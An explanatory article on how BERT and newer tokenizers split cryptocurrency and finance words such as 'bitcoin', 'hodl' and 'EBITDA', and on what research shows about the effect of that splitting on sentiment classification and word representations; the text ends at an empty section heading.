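# How pretrained language models split domain-specific words missing from their vocabulary, and what this does to sentiment classification

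## How a language model turns a post into a sentiment label

Sentiment classification means sorting texts by the attitude they express, usually into positive, neutral and negative. Finance researchers apply it to news and social media posts, hoping that investors' mood will help explain or predict prices. The usual tool is now a pretrained language model, a neural network that a laboratory trains once on a large amount of general text and that other people then adapt to their own tasks. The model can process text only as pieces from a fixed list, so a word missing from the list is split into several smaller pieces. "Bitcoin" is missing from the list used by BERT, a model that Google released in October 2018 and the starting point for much of the work on cryptocurrency posts. Researchers have blamed this splitting for errors in classifying the sentiment of those posts. Judging that claim requires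 knowing how the model turns a post into a label.

### From text to label

Someone might post "Bitcoin fell again today, but I will hodl." "Hodl" is traders' slang for keeping a coin instead of selling it, so a reader who knows the slang would probably call the post positive, or bullish.

The tokenizer processes the post first. For the version of BERT that ignores capitals, it converts the text to lower case, separates the punctuation and looks up each word in the vocabulary, a list of about 30,000 tokens. A token is a unit that the model reads, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. "Fell", "again" and "today" are in the vocabulary, but "bitcoin" and "hodl" are not, so the tokenizer splits each of them into subwords, which are tokens that make up only part of a word. It also adds a special classification token at the front, which doesn't represent any word.

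Every token has its own embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two BERT models. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the post and adds a second vector for the token's position. When the input is a pair of sentences, it adds a third vector to show which sentence the token belongs to. None of these vectors depends on the neighbouring words, so "fell" has the same embedding in "bitcoin fell" and "rain fell".

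Next, twelve transformer layers add context. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the post, including later ones, and gives some more weight than others. In these layers, "but" can weaken the effect of "fell", and the model can combine the pieces of "bitcoin" into something that works like one word, if it has learned to.

To turn these vectors into a label, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses only the final vector of the classification token, as a summary of the whole input. A classification layer multiplies this vector by a small matrix with one row per label, which gives one score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and 2 for negative become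 probabilities of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The post then gets the label "negative", which would be a mistake for the post about hodling.

In *Forecasting Cryptocurrency Returns from Sentiment Signals*, Ider and Lessmann (2022) built classifiers of this kind for news articles, tweets and Reddit posts about Bitcoin and Ethereum.

### What the model learns, and when

The embeddings form a table with one row per token. With 30,000 rows of 768 numbers each, the table holds about 23 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the 110 million parameters in the smaller BERT. These numbers mean nothing until training has adjusted them, so the vocabulary has to exist before training starts. A word added afterwards gets a row that the original training never adjusted. The vocabulary also has to be fixed in advance because the model must give a probability to every token during its first training, so the size of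 its output depends on the vocabulary.

That first training is pretraining, and it needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues took 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict them from the rest. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged, so that the model would not come to depend on a marker that never appears in actual use. They also trained the model to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Predicting a hidden word can draw on knowledge of both language and the world. To fill the gap in "the shares ___ after the profit warning", it helps to have learned that shares rise and fall, and that they tend to fall after a profit warning.

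The quality of a token's embedding depends on how often the token appeared in the pretraining text. A common word's embedding is learned from a huge number of sentences, while a word that rarely occurs in books or on Wikipedia has few to learn from. If the tokenizer splits the rare word, those few sentences instead train the embeddings of its pieces, which other words share.

The researcher next fine-tunes the pretrained model by adding the classification layer and training on labelled examples of the task. With three labels, the new layer has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, but standard fine-tuning also adjusts all the other numbers in the model. Fine-tuning takes little computing time; Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results within an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. On SST-2, a test that asks whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative,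 the smaller BERT reached 93.5% accuracy after fine-tuning on 67,000 examples.

Film reviews use ordinary English, but with cryptocurrency posts, fine-tuning may also have to teach the model what some of the words mean. It can do this only for words that occur in the labelled examples. The result also depends on how much of the model the researcher allows to change. Ider and Lessmann trained one classifier in which only the final layer could change and another in which every layer could. They expected the first to do worse because its pretrained layers could not adapt to the new kind of text.

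### Why pieces, and not whole words

Before language models split words, they used a list of whole words and replaced anything not on it with a single "unknown" symbol, as Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) describe in *Between words and characters*, a history of the subject. The example post would have become "unknown fell again today, but I will unknown", and the model could not have told bitcoin, ethereum and hodl apart. Mielke and colleagues point out that this throws away words that are often "useful anchors of meaning", and that it is hopeless for languages that form new words freely.

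The fix for words missing from the vocabulary came from machine translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, broke rare words into frequent character sequences and translated from English into German. They scored each system from 0 to 100 on the test words that had never occurred in training. A system that used an unknown symbol inevitably scored 0, while two systems with subwords scored 29 and 34. A system that looked missing words up in a bilingual dictionary scored 37, but it did worse than the subword systems on the larger group of rare words.

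Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare German words and found that most were compounds, names, loanwords or words with a regular ending, which a good translator could work out from their parts. They expected no benefit from splits whose parts do not translate on their own. By this reasoning, the German compound for "sewage treatment plant" is a good candidate for splitting, while a coined cryptocurrency name such as "ethereum" is a much worse one. The method also does not guarantee that words will be split in sensible places.

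Feeding in single characters would avoid the issue, but it makes the input much longer, and the model must first learn how letters form words, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that the best language models still rely almost exclusively on subwords. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3, according to Schaeffer and Koyejo's *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). A larger vocabulary leaves fewer words to split, but none of this size covers every coin and slang term. BERT still has an unknown symbol, but in the tokenizer code of PaddleNLP, an open-source library, a word becomes that symbol only when no combination of pieces from the vocabulary can spell it.

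### How to score a classifier

Studies of these classifiers mostly report accuracy, macro F1 or both. Accuracy is the share of posts that get the right label. It can make a bad classifier look good when one label is much more common than the others, as on cryptocurrency forums. Chen, Després and colleagues (2019), in *What makes cryptocurrencies special?*, collected about 1.5 million messages from StockTwits, a social network for investors where users can label their own posts. Users had labeled 576,350 of the messages bullish and 130,511 bearish. A program that always answered "bullish" would be right on 82% of the labeled messages.

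Macro F1 guards against this. Precision for a label is the share of posts the model gives that label that are labeled correctly. Recall is the share of posts with that true label that the model labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

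Suppose that 100 posts are in truth 70 positive, 20 neutral and 10 negative, and that a classifier sorts them like this:

| True label | Called positive | Called neutral | Called negative | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (70) | 60 | 6 | 4 | 60/72 = 0.83 | 60/70 = 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Neutral (20) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10/17 = 0.59 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Negative (10) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.48 |

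Accuracy is (60 + 10 + 5) / 100, or 75%. Macro F1 is the average of the last column, 0.62. A program that labeled every post positive would have an accuracy of 70%, almost as high, but its F1 scores would be 0.82, 0 and 0, for a macro F1 of 0.27.

### Three reasons for misreading a domain word

Suppose a classifier mislabels the hodl post as negative because of its unusual words. At least three things could have gone wrong with such a word, and they need different fixes.

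Splitting a word can distort its meaning. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) point out in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* that the embedding of a piece has to serve every word that contains it, so it may bring in meanings unrelated to the word at hand. Ider and Lessmann raise the same problem, writing that BERT breaks "bitcoin" into subwords like "bit" and "coin".

Another is unfamiliarity. The model had little or no chance to learn the word because it was rare in the pretraining text or did not exist yet. Giving the word its own token would not have helped much, because training would hardly have adjusted that token's row in the table.

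The third possibility is that the model has learned the word well, but from text where it has a different polarity. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020) treat this as a problem in its own right in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*. In an example from *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016), "soft" expresses a different sentiment in a forum about sports than in one about toy animals. Polarity can also change over time. "Terrific" used to be negative, and Hamilton, Clark and colleagues estimate that more than 5% of the English words that carry sentiment completely switched polarity over 150 years.

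The best-known evidence on shifted polarity comes from finance and predates BERT. Researchers then measured the tone of a company report by counting its negative words, often using a list that Harvard researchers had made for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, checked that list against 50,115 annual reports by American companies from 1994 to 2008. Of the negative words it counted, 73.8% were words that are not normally negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability". The list also included "vice", which in annual reports mostly appears in the title "vice-president". Other words reflected a company's industry rather than its performance, such as "crude" for oil firms, "cancer" for drug makers and "mine" for mining companies. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" made up more than a quarter of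 the words counted as negative.

Loughran and McDonald drew up a list of 2,337 words that are negative in finance. About half were also on the Harvard list after they expanded it to include inflected forms. When they sorted companies by the share of Harvard words in their reports, they found no pattern in share price movements in the days after publication, but they found a clear one with their own list. The effect is small, however (a correlation of −0.021 with returns, against −0.004 for the Harvard list), and the two lists gave similar results once they reduced the weight of very common words, so a few everyday words seem to have caused most of the Harvard list's weaker results.

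A word's polarity can also change within finance. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the words Loughran and McDonald classed as negative have become less negative in annual reports over time.

This work is useful for the question of splitting because "tax" and "cost" are ordinary words that no tokenizer needs to split and every language model has seen. It shows that a domain can cause misreadings even when words stay whole. The numbers should not be applied to BERT, though, because a word list gives "tax" the same polarity everywhere, whereas BERT computes a new vector for it in each sentence, and fine-tuning on labelled financial text can correct associations learned from general text.

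In a similar case, Chen and colleagues built a word list from StockTwits messages about cryptocurrencies, with terms such as "hodl" that existing lists lacked. It classified new messages with 32% higher accuracy than Loughran and McDonald's list. The difference must come from new words, new uses of old words and emojis, not from splitting, because counting words from a list involves no subwords.

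These three problems often occur together. Splitting is closely tied to rarity because the algorithms that build vocabularies give whole tokens to frequent words and leave other words to be assembled from parts. Garí Soler and colleagues measured this difference in frequency using pairs of English nouns that each had a single meaning. The nouns typically occurred about 5,600 times per billion words of text in pairs where BERT's tokenizer split neither noun, and about 35 times in pairs where it split both. People also use old words in new ways on the same forums where they coin words like "hodl".

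If posts with many split words get worse labels, that result fits all three explanations. Adding "bitcoin" to the vocabulary and then training on a million cryptocurrency posts does not show which explanation is right either, since the extra training would make the word more familiar even if the tokenizer still split it. To show that splitting causes the worse labels, a study has to keep the words, the training text and the labels the same, and change only where the tokenizer splits the words.

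## How the splitting rules treat cryptocurrency words

BERT's tokenizer is deterministic and splits each word without regard to the rest of the sentence, so "bitcoin" produces the same pieces in every post. Anyone with the vocabulary file can work out those pieces by hand, without running an experiment. The tokenizer splits some cryptocurrency words much better than others, and the usual account of how it splits "bitcoin" is probably a little wrong.

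### Longest match first

BERT splits words using a method called WordPiece. According to Google Research's *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*, the tokenizer finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and repeats this on the remainder until nothing is left. Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) also call this strategy maximum matching in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*. Pieces after the first are marked with "##" and have separate vocabulary entries, so a vocabulary can contain "coin" without containing "##coin".

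BERT's vocabulary lacks "bitcoin", so the tokenizer drops letters from the end, one at a time, until it reaches "bit", which is in the vocabulary. It then looks for the remaining letters, "coin", as an entry with the "##" mark. If the vocabulary had "##coin", the word would split into two pieces, roughly as Ider and Lessmann describe. The vocabulary most likely lacks it, in which case the tokenizer tries "##coi", then finds "##co" and finally "##in". The model then receives "bit", "##co" and "##in", none of which means money. Hugging Face, a company that hosts pretrained models, publishes BERT's vocabulary as a text file, which can be searched for "##coin" to check.

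BERT's tokenizer takes the longest matching piece at each step without checking how the rest of the word will split, so it can miss a sensible split even when the vocabulary contains the right pieces. *AVocaDo* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT splits "kickstand" into "kicks", "##tan" and "##d". The tokenizer takes "kicks" instead of "kick" because it is longer, which leaves "tand" rather than "stand".

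### Which pieces mean something on their own

Hong and colleagues print splits for several kinds of word that also appear on cryptocurrency forums. Compounds can split into their component words, as in "thunder" and "##bolt". Invented names and new coinages split less cleanly. For example, "verizon" becomes "ve", "##riz" and "##on", and "brexit" becomes "br", "##ex" and "##it". Abbreviations split into a letter or two and the rest, as when "htc", a phone maker, becomes "h" and "##tc". Even "tweet" becomes "t", "##wee" and "##t".

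The table shows how the rule splits nine cryptocurrency and trading words. These splits are likely but unconfirmed, and the boundaries inside "ethereum" are the least certain.

| Word | Likely split in uncased BERT | What the first piece means as a word |
|---|---|---|
| bitcoin | bit + ##co + ##in | a small amount, or a binary digit |
| ethereum | et + ##her + ##eum | "and" in Latin and French |
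| blockchain | block + ##chain | a solid lump, or to obstruct |
| crypto | crypt + ##o | a burial chamber |
| defi (decentralised finance) | def + ##i | an abbreviation with several uses |
| nft (non-fungible token) | n + ##ft | only a letter |
| binance (an exchange) | bin + ##ance | a container, often for rubbish |
| bullish | bull + ##ish | an animal, or an optimistic trader |
| bearish | bear + ##ish | an animal, a pessimistic trader, or to carry |

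Only the first piece of a split word uses the embedding of an independent word. "Chain" and "##chain" have separate rows in the embedding table, and pretraining adjusts the row for "##chain" only when that piece appears after the start of a word. Similarly, the model receives "bluetooth" as "blue" and "##tooth", and the embedding of "##tooth" reflects the few words that contain it. This weakens a common complaint about splitting, made by Hong and colleagues, that "blue" and "tooth" together mean something completely different from "bluetooth". The tokenizer doesn't make the embeddings of "tooth" and "##tooth" similar, though they may still end up similar because words like "sawtooth" have to do with teeth.

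By this reasoning, "crypto" and "binance" look like the more worrying cases for sentiment. Their first pieces, "crypt" and "bin", have the same embeddings as the words for a tomb and a rubbish container, which are unrelated to cryptocurrency. "Ethereum" and "nft" are less misleading because their pieces mean so little. "Bullish" and "bearish" split well. They share the ending "##ish" and differ only in "bull" and "bear", which traders also use as separate words in the same sense. A model pretrained on text about bull markets therefore already has useful information about "bullish", which it would lack if the word were a new, untrained token.

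### Where the vocabulary comes from

How a word splits depends on the model's list of tokens, which an algorithm builds from a training text. The most common algorithm is byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich and colleagues adapted for translation. It starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the list reaches the size the designers chose.

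Take a tiny training text in which "join" occurs 6 times, "bit" 5 times, "coin" 4 times, "fit" 3 times and "in" twice. At the start, the pair "i" and "n" occurs 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 times, more than any other, so it merges first:

| Step | Merge | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n → in | 12 |
| 2 | o + in → oin | 10 |
| 3 | i + t → it | 8 |
| 4 | j + oin → join | 6 |
| 5 | b + it → bit | 5 |
| 6 | c + oin → coin | 4 |

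To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. If the designers had stopped after five merges, "bitcoin" would start as b, i, t, c, o, i, n. The first merge joins the last two letters, the second makes "oin", the third makes "it" and the fifth makes "bit", so the result is "bit", "c" and "oin". A sixth merge would have made it "bit" and "coin". The only reason that merge came so late is that "coin" was less common in the training text than "join" and "bit". More merges would not make "bitcoin" a single token in this example, because the word never occurs in the training text.

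WordPiece builds its list in much the same way but chooses its merges differently. Google never released the training code, so *WordPiece tokenization*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, offers only a best guess from the published literature. The usual reconstruction gives each pair a score:

score = occurrences of the pair / (occurrences of the first token × occurrences of the second token)

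WordPiece's score favours pairs of tokens that seldom appear apart. In the toy text, "i" occurs 20 times and "n" 12 times, always after an "i", so "in" scores 12 / (20 × 12) = 0.05. The letter "c" occurs 4 times, always before an "o", and "o" occurs 10 times, so "co" scores 4 / (4 × 10) = 0.10. WordPiece would therefore start by merging "co" or "jo", which have the same score, whereas byte-pair encoding started with "in". As a result, the two methods can split "coin" differently even when they learn from the same text.

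*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, the unigram tokenizer, which works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very long list of candidate tokens, gives each a probability, and removes the ones that contribute least to explaining the training text. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, uses this method. To split a word, the tokenizer compares the possible splits by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in each. If "bit" had probability 0.01, "coin" 0.002, "co" 0.01 and "in" 0.02, then "bit" and "coin" would score 0.00002, ten times as much as "bit", "co" and "in". Because it compares splits of the whole word, this method can avoid the "kickstand" mistake. It can also produce several different splits of the same word, which some developers use during training to make a model less dependent on any one of them.

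All three methods favor frequent words, so the date and source of the training text strongly affect which words get whole tokens. The books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT contained few sentences about cryptocurrencies. "DeFi" and "NFT" came into wide use only in 2020 and 2021, so no method for choosing merges could have given them whole tokens in 2018.

### RoBERTa and newer models

RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Facebook trained on much more text in 2019. It uses the byte-pair vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens: 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and a marker for the end of a text. OpenAI built that vocabulary from web pages that Reddit users had linked to by the end of 2017, a year when they often discussed bitcoin, so it probably has whole tokens for "Bitcoin" and "blockchain" in the middle of a sentence. If so, RoBERTa doesn't have the problem that researchers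 describe in BERT, at least for "Bitcoin".

The qualification "in the middle of a sentence" matters because this kind of tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token and keeps capital letters. "Bitcoin" at the start of a post, "Bitcoin" after a space, "bitcoin" and "BITCOIN" are therefore four different strings, and some may have their own tokens while others are split. Uncased BERT treats all four alike. In informal posts, where people write "hodl", "Hodl" and "HODL", the newer approach can turn one word into several different token sequences.

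Vocabularies have grown since then. Alqahtani and colleagues put OpenAI's at about 100,000 tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and about 200,000 in GPT-4o. Current models are also trained on more recent text, so they are likely to have whole tokens for the common coin names. But a larger vocabulary may still split a particular English word, since other languages take up much of the added room. The multilingual version of BERT has 119,547 tokens, four times as many as the English one, but *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019) points out that they cover 104 languages. That is an average of about 1,150 per language.

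EBITDA, a term from traditional finance, is a measure of profit that stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. *KL3M Tokenizers* (Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito, 2025) shows that GPT-2 and RoBERTa split it into "E", "BIT" and "DA", while GPT-4o and Llama 3 split it into "EB", "IT" and "DA". The newer vocabularies are more than twice as long, but the word still takes three tokens, and only one boundary has moved. Neither split keeps "EBIT" whole, though it is also a common measure of profit and would have been the natural first piece.

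Giving a word its own token doesn't always help either. Alqahtani and colleagues report that GPT-4o's larger vocabulary added rare tokens that had too little training, which sometimes led to unexpected behaviour. Their best-known example comes from earlier GPT models, where "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, had its own token but appeared so rarely in training that it could trigger erratic output. The name of a coin that was briefly famous when a laboratory built its vocabulary, but that hardly appears in the text later used to train the model, could cause the same problem.

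### Emojis

Many posts about cryptocurrencies use a rocket emoji for a rising price and a gem emoji for holding on, so the word list that Chen and colleagues built from StockTwits included emojis. BERT's tokenizer replaces very long words, and anything it can't spell from its pieces, with a single unknown symbol, according to the documentation of one implementation, TensorFlow's *text.WordpieceTokenizer*. Most emojis aren't in BERT's vocabulary, so the rocket and the gem both become that symbol, and the model can't tell them apart.

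More text is lost when the writer leaves out the space before an emoji. The tokenizer splits off punctuation first, but it doesn't count emoji as punctuation, so it treats "bullish" with a rocket directly attached as one word. It matches "bull" and "##ish" but can't match the rocket, so it replaces the whole word with a single unknown symbol, which removes the clearest sentiment word in the post.

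RoBERTa and the GPT models avoid this because their vocabularies start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each of the 256 possible bytes has a token, so these tokenizers can represent any character. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, the rocket emoji consists of the bytes F0, 9F, 9A and 80, and the gem of F0, 9F, 92 and 8E. Each emoji takes four tokens, or fewer if it was common enough in the training text for some of its bytes to merge. Both start with the same two bytes, so the model has to learn each emoji from the rest of the sequence. That may be hard for a rare emoji, but the model does receive the information it needs to distinguish it from others.

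Comparing BERT and RoBERTa on posts full of emojis therefore tests more than how they split words. RoBERTa may do better only because it receives symbols that BERT's tokenizer discards.

### Measuring how finely a text is split

To compare whole texts and not just single words, researchers use an average, which Hong and colleagues call the fragment score:

fragmentation = number of tokens / number of words

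A fragmentation score of 1 means that every word stayed whole. The post "Bitcoin fell again today, but I will hodl" has eight words. If "bitcoin" becomes three tokens, "hodl" becomes two, and the other six words stay whole, the post has 11 tokens, excluding punctuation, and a score of 11/8, or about 1.4. The two words an analyst would care about most average 2.5 tokens each, but the six unsplit words lower the score for the whole post.

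The score also depends on whether a word counts every time it occurs or only once. In biomedical and computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, Hong and colleagues found that BERT splits words typical of a domain into more pieces than other words. Their program added words to the vocabulary for as long as the score stayed above 3, which took at least 700 words on each of the four datasets. Ordinary text could hardly average more than three tokens per word, because single-token words such as "the" and "of" make up so much of it. Hong and colleagues therefore probably counted each distinct word once, which gives rare words far more weight. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both counted words the same way.

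The most detailed figures for financial text come from Bommarito and colleagues. They built byte-pair tokenizers from laws, court opinions, patents and company filings, and compared them with general ones on 20 to 100 documents of each kind. They measured tokens per character rather than per word, which avoids deciding what counts as a word. An English word and its space take up about six characters, so 0.2 tokens per character is very roughly 1.2 tokens per word. The KL3M column shows their tokenizer that keeps capital letters and has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

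| Text | GPT-2 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | KL3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 0.212 | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Company filings to the US regulator | 0.372 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.182 |
| Congressional hearings | 0.377 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.229 |
| US federal statutes | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.318 |

With GPT-2's vocabulary, company filings need 76% more tokens per character than general text. With the vocabularies of GPT-4o and Llama 3, they need slightly fewer than general text. Most of GPT-2's excess probably has little to do with financial words, so this comparison is weak evidence that newer vocabularies split those words less. Bommarito and colleagues kept the layout of the documents, and filings are full of tables, spaces and line breaks, which newer tokenizers encode in fewer tokens. The hearings show a similar excess, though they contain no specialized financial vocabulary.

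Their counts for ten financial terms, such as "EBITDA", "quarterly dividend" and "market capitalization", support the same conclusion. GPT-2 splits each term into 3.8 tokens on average and GPT-4o into 3.2, so GPT-2 produces 19% more tokens, compared with 88% more on the filings. KL3M averages 3.1 tokens per term, only slightly fewer than GPT-4o, although its designers built it for such terms.

Bommarito and colleagues nevertheless claim that KL3M uses up to 39% fewer tokens on financial terms, based on an average of 4.3 tokens per term for Llama 3. That average seems to include a marker for the start of the text. They show "EBITDA" as three pieces in Llama 3 but count four, and they count five for RoBERTa, which has the same splits as GPT-2. Without the marker, Llama 3 would need about 3.3 tokens per term, and KL3M would use about 6% fewer. Even with the marker, KL3M would use 28% fewer,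 because 39% is how many more tokens Llama 3 needs. It is also unclear which OpenAI tokenizer they tested. They name the one with 100,000 tokens, but their remark that KL3M's vocabulary is 35% smaller fits the one with 200,000.

None of this text comes from cryptocurrency forums. Filings represent forum language poorly because they use established terms in standard spelling, while forum posts contain slang, coin tickers and misspellings. Bommarito and colleagues warn that a fixed vocabulary may handle terms newer than its training text badly. A tokenizer for financial documents could keep "EBITDA" whole and still split "hodl".

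A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. Bommarito and colleagues did not test whether models that use their tokenizers perform better at any task. Alqahtani and colleagues, reviewing other work, conclude that fragmentation correlates only weakly with performance. One reason may be that splitting, unlike the unknown symbol, preserves which word the writer used. "Bit", "##co" and "##in" in that order always spell "bitcoin", so BERT may have learned to combine them. The evidence of whether it has is in the vectors that BERT's layers compute from the pieces, not in the vocabulary file.

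## How well models represent words that have been split

If BERT has learned to combine "bit", "##co" and "##in", the vectors for those pieces should together resemble the vectors of related words. To check this, researchers run the model on sentences that contain the word and average the vectors of its pieces from one layer into a single vector. They then compare two words by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

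One similarity means little on its own, so researchers collect many pairs of words and rank them twice, by the model's similarities and by a reference. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* pairs without ties:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

With four pairs, swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the correlation from 1 to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

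### Split and unsplit words in BERT

Garí Soler and colleagues built SPLIT-SIM, a dataset of word pairs in which BERT's tokenizer splits neither word, one word or both. For example, "accordion" and "guitar" stay whole, while "tomfoolery" becomes four pieces and "loafing" two. Each word's vector is an average over ten sentences from the web.

The reference similarities come from WordNet, a database that arranges the senses of English words in a tree of categories:

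similarity = 2 × depth of the closest shared category / (depth of the first sense + depth of the second sense)

Two words at depth 10 that share a category at depth 8 score 16/20, or 0.8. This measure is a rough reference because its scores correlated with human judgements of nouns at 0.55 to 0.64 on three existing datasets and at 0.24 on a dataset of rare words. Even a very good model would therefore score well below 1.

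Since split words are usually rare, Garí Soler and colleagues also made a balanced version, restricted to words that occur between about 180 and 5,600 times per billion words. The table gives rank correlations on that version, multiplied by 100. CharacterBERT is a variant of BERT that builds one vector per word from its letters, so it never splits words. Its columns use the same pairs, grouped by how BERT's tokenizer handles them.

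| Words | BERT, neither split | BERT, one split | BERT, both split | CharacterBERT, neither | CharacterBERT, one | CharacterBERT, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 52 | 47 | 44 | 52 | 49 | 47 |
| Nouns with several senses | 39 | 45 | 41 | 41 | 46 | 40 |
| Verbs with one sense | 53 | 39 | 42 | 54 | 32 | 32 |
| Verbs with several senses | 46 | 39 | 39 | 46 | 37 | 35 |

For pairs of nouns with one sense, BERT does worse when one word is split and worse still when both are. It shows no such drop for nouns with several senses, and nobody has a good explanation. Garí Soler and colleagues checked whether the unsplit nouns were unusually ambiguous, which might have explained the missing drop, but the verbs were even more ambiguous. BERT's drops for verbs look large but are not statistically significant, because there are far fewer verb pairs.

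Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that splitting harms the representation of many words. However, CharacterBERT, which splits nothing, also does worse on the words that BERT splits. It loses five of the eight points that BERT loses on single-sense nouns, and more than BERT on verbs, so much of the drop probably comes from the words themselves. Frequency may still play a part, because even in the balanced set the unsplit single-sense nouns are typically about four times as common as the split ones, down from about 160 times in the full set. CharacterBERT is also an imperfect control, since its developers trained it on partly different text.

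Differences between BERT's layers are better evidence that split words need extra processing. Except for nouns with several senses, pairs with split words do worse in the early layers but then improve faster than other pairs. Because many words share a piece such as "##co", the model needs the neighbouring pieces and the rest of the sentence to narrow down what the piece means. An unsplit word starts with its own embedding, so it has less room to improve. CharacterBERT, which has no pieces to combine, changes much less from layer to layer.

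Using only the longest piece of each word lowered BERT's score for pairs of split single-sense nouns from 43 to 26 on the full dataset. The first piece, the only one that has the embedding of an independent word, was often the least useful, which makes the "crypt" in "crypto" and the "bin" in "binance" a little less worrying. When both single-sense nouns were split, BERT scored 37 on pairs with at most five pieces in total and 49 on pairs with more, so a high fragmentation score is a poor guide to how well BERT represents a word.

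Where a word is split may matter more. For pairs of split nouns with several senses, BERT scored 52 when the splits kept the words' roots whole and 38 when they cut through a root. CharacterBERT scored 36 and 41, respectively, on the same pairs, so the difference is unlikely to come from the words alone. For single-sense nouns, though, BERT did slightly better when the splits cut through a root.

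### Why two split words look alike

BERT gives pairs of split words higher similarities than other pairs, even though the reference similarities are the same on average. This may be partly because pieces marked "##" occur in similar positions and so have similar embeddings. That effect seems small, since random pairs of such pieces have an average similarity of 0.46 in BERT's embedding table, against 0.44 for random pairs of unmarked tokens. CharacterBERT also gives these pairs higher similarities, so the pieces can't fully explain the difference.

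A similarity of 0.7 between "bitcoin" and "ethereum" therefore isn't comparable with 0.7 between "gold" and "silver". Garí Soler and colleagues found this problem in a second test, where a classifier had to decide from cosine similarity alone whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. With equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs among the split words, accuracy with BERT's vectors was 70% when neither form of the word was split, 67% when one was and 57% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. CharacterBERT's accuracy was 66% to 67% in all three cases.

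The classifier learned its cutoff from unsplit words only and applied it to split words, whose similarities run higher. It recognised just 18 of the 97 "different" pairs in which both forms were split. A separate cutoff for split words might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, so this result may not be much clearer evidence against splitting than the noun and verb scores.

### Pieces taken out of their words

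An earlier study, *Domain adaptation challenges of BERT in tokenization and sub-word representations* (Nayak, Timmapathini and colleagues, 2020), reported less favorable results for BERT. It compared short words with versions of them marked as continuations of a longer word, such as "active" with "##active". The average similarity was about 0.66 when the vocabulary contained the marked version, and about 0.48 when it didn't and the tokenizer had to use smaller pieces.

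A word and its marked counterpart, like "chain" and "##chain", are separate tokens, so it isn't obvious that these similarities should be high. Garí Soler and colleagues object that BERT splits "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "##hi" and "##king", where "##king" has nothing to do with kings. A low similarity between "king" and "##king" would suggest that BERT had learned to distinguish their meanings.

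Nayak and colleagues also split "saturated", which has its own token in BERT's vocabulary, into "##sat", "##ura" and "##ted". In the sentence "pork has saturated fat", BERT's representations of the whole word and the split word had a similarity of 0.57. The whole word's nearest neighbours included "bacon", "nutrition" and "cereal", while those of the pieces included "destruction", "egypt" and "erosion". The pieces represented the word badly, but BERT would never normally receive this input, because its tokenizer always keeps "saturated" whole. It therefore had little opportunity in pretraining to learn what those three pieces mean together without a word-initial piece before them. The pieces of "bitcoin", by contrast, did occur together in its training text.

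The results on misspellings are closer to forum language, where "hodl" began as a misspelling of "hold". "Cabbage" had a similarity of 0.88 with "onion" but only 0.33 with "ccabbage", 0.44 with "cababge" and 0.63 with "cabbagee". Across a collection of common misspellings, the average similarity to the correct spelling was 0.47 when the error was near the start of the word and 0.55 when it was near the end. BERT's tokenizer works from left to right, so an early error can change all the pieces that follow.

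### French legal, medical and energy terms

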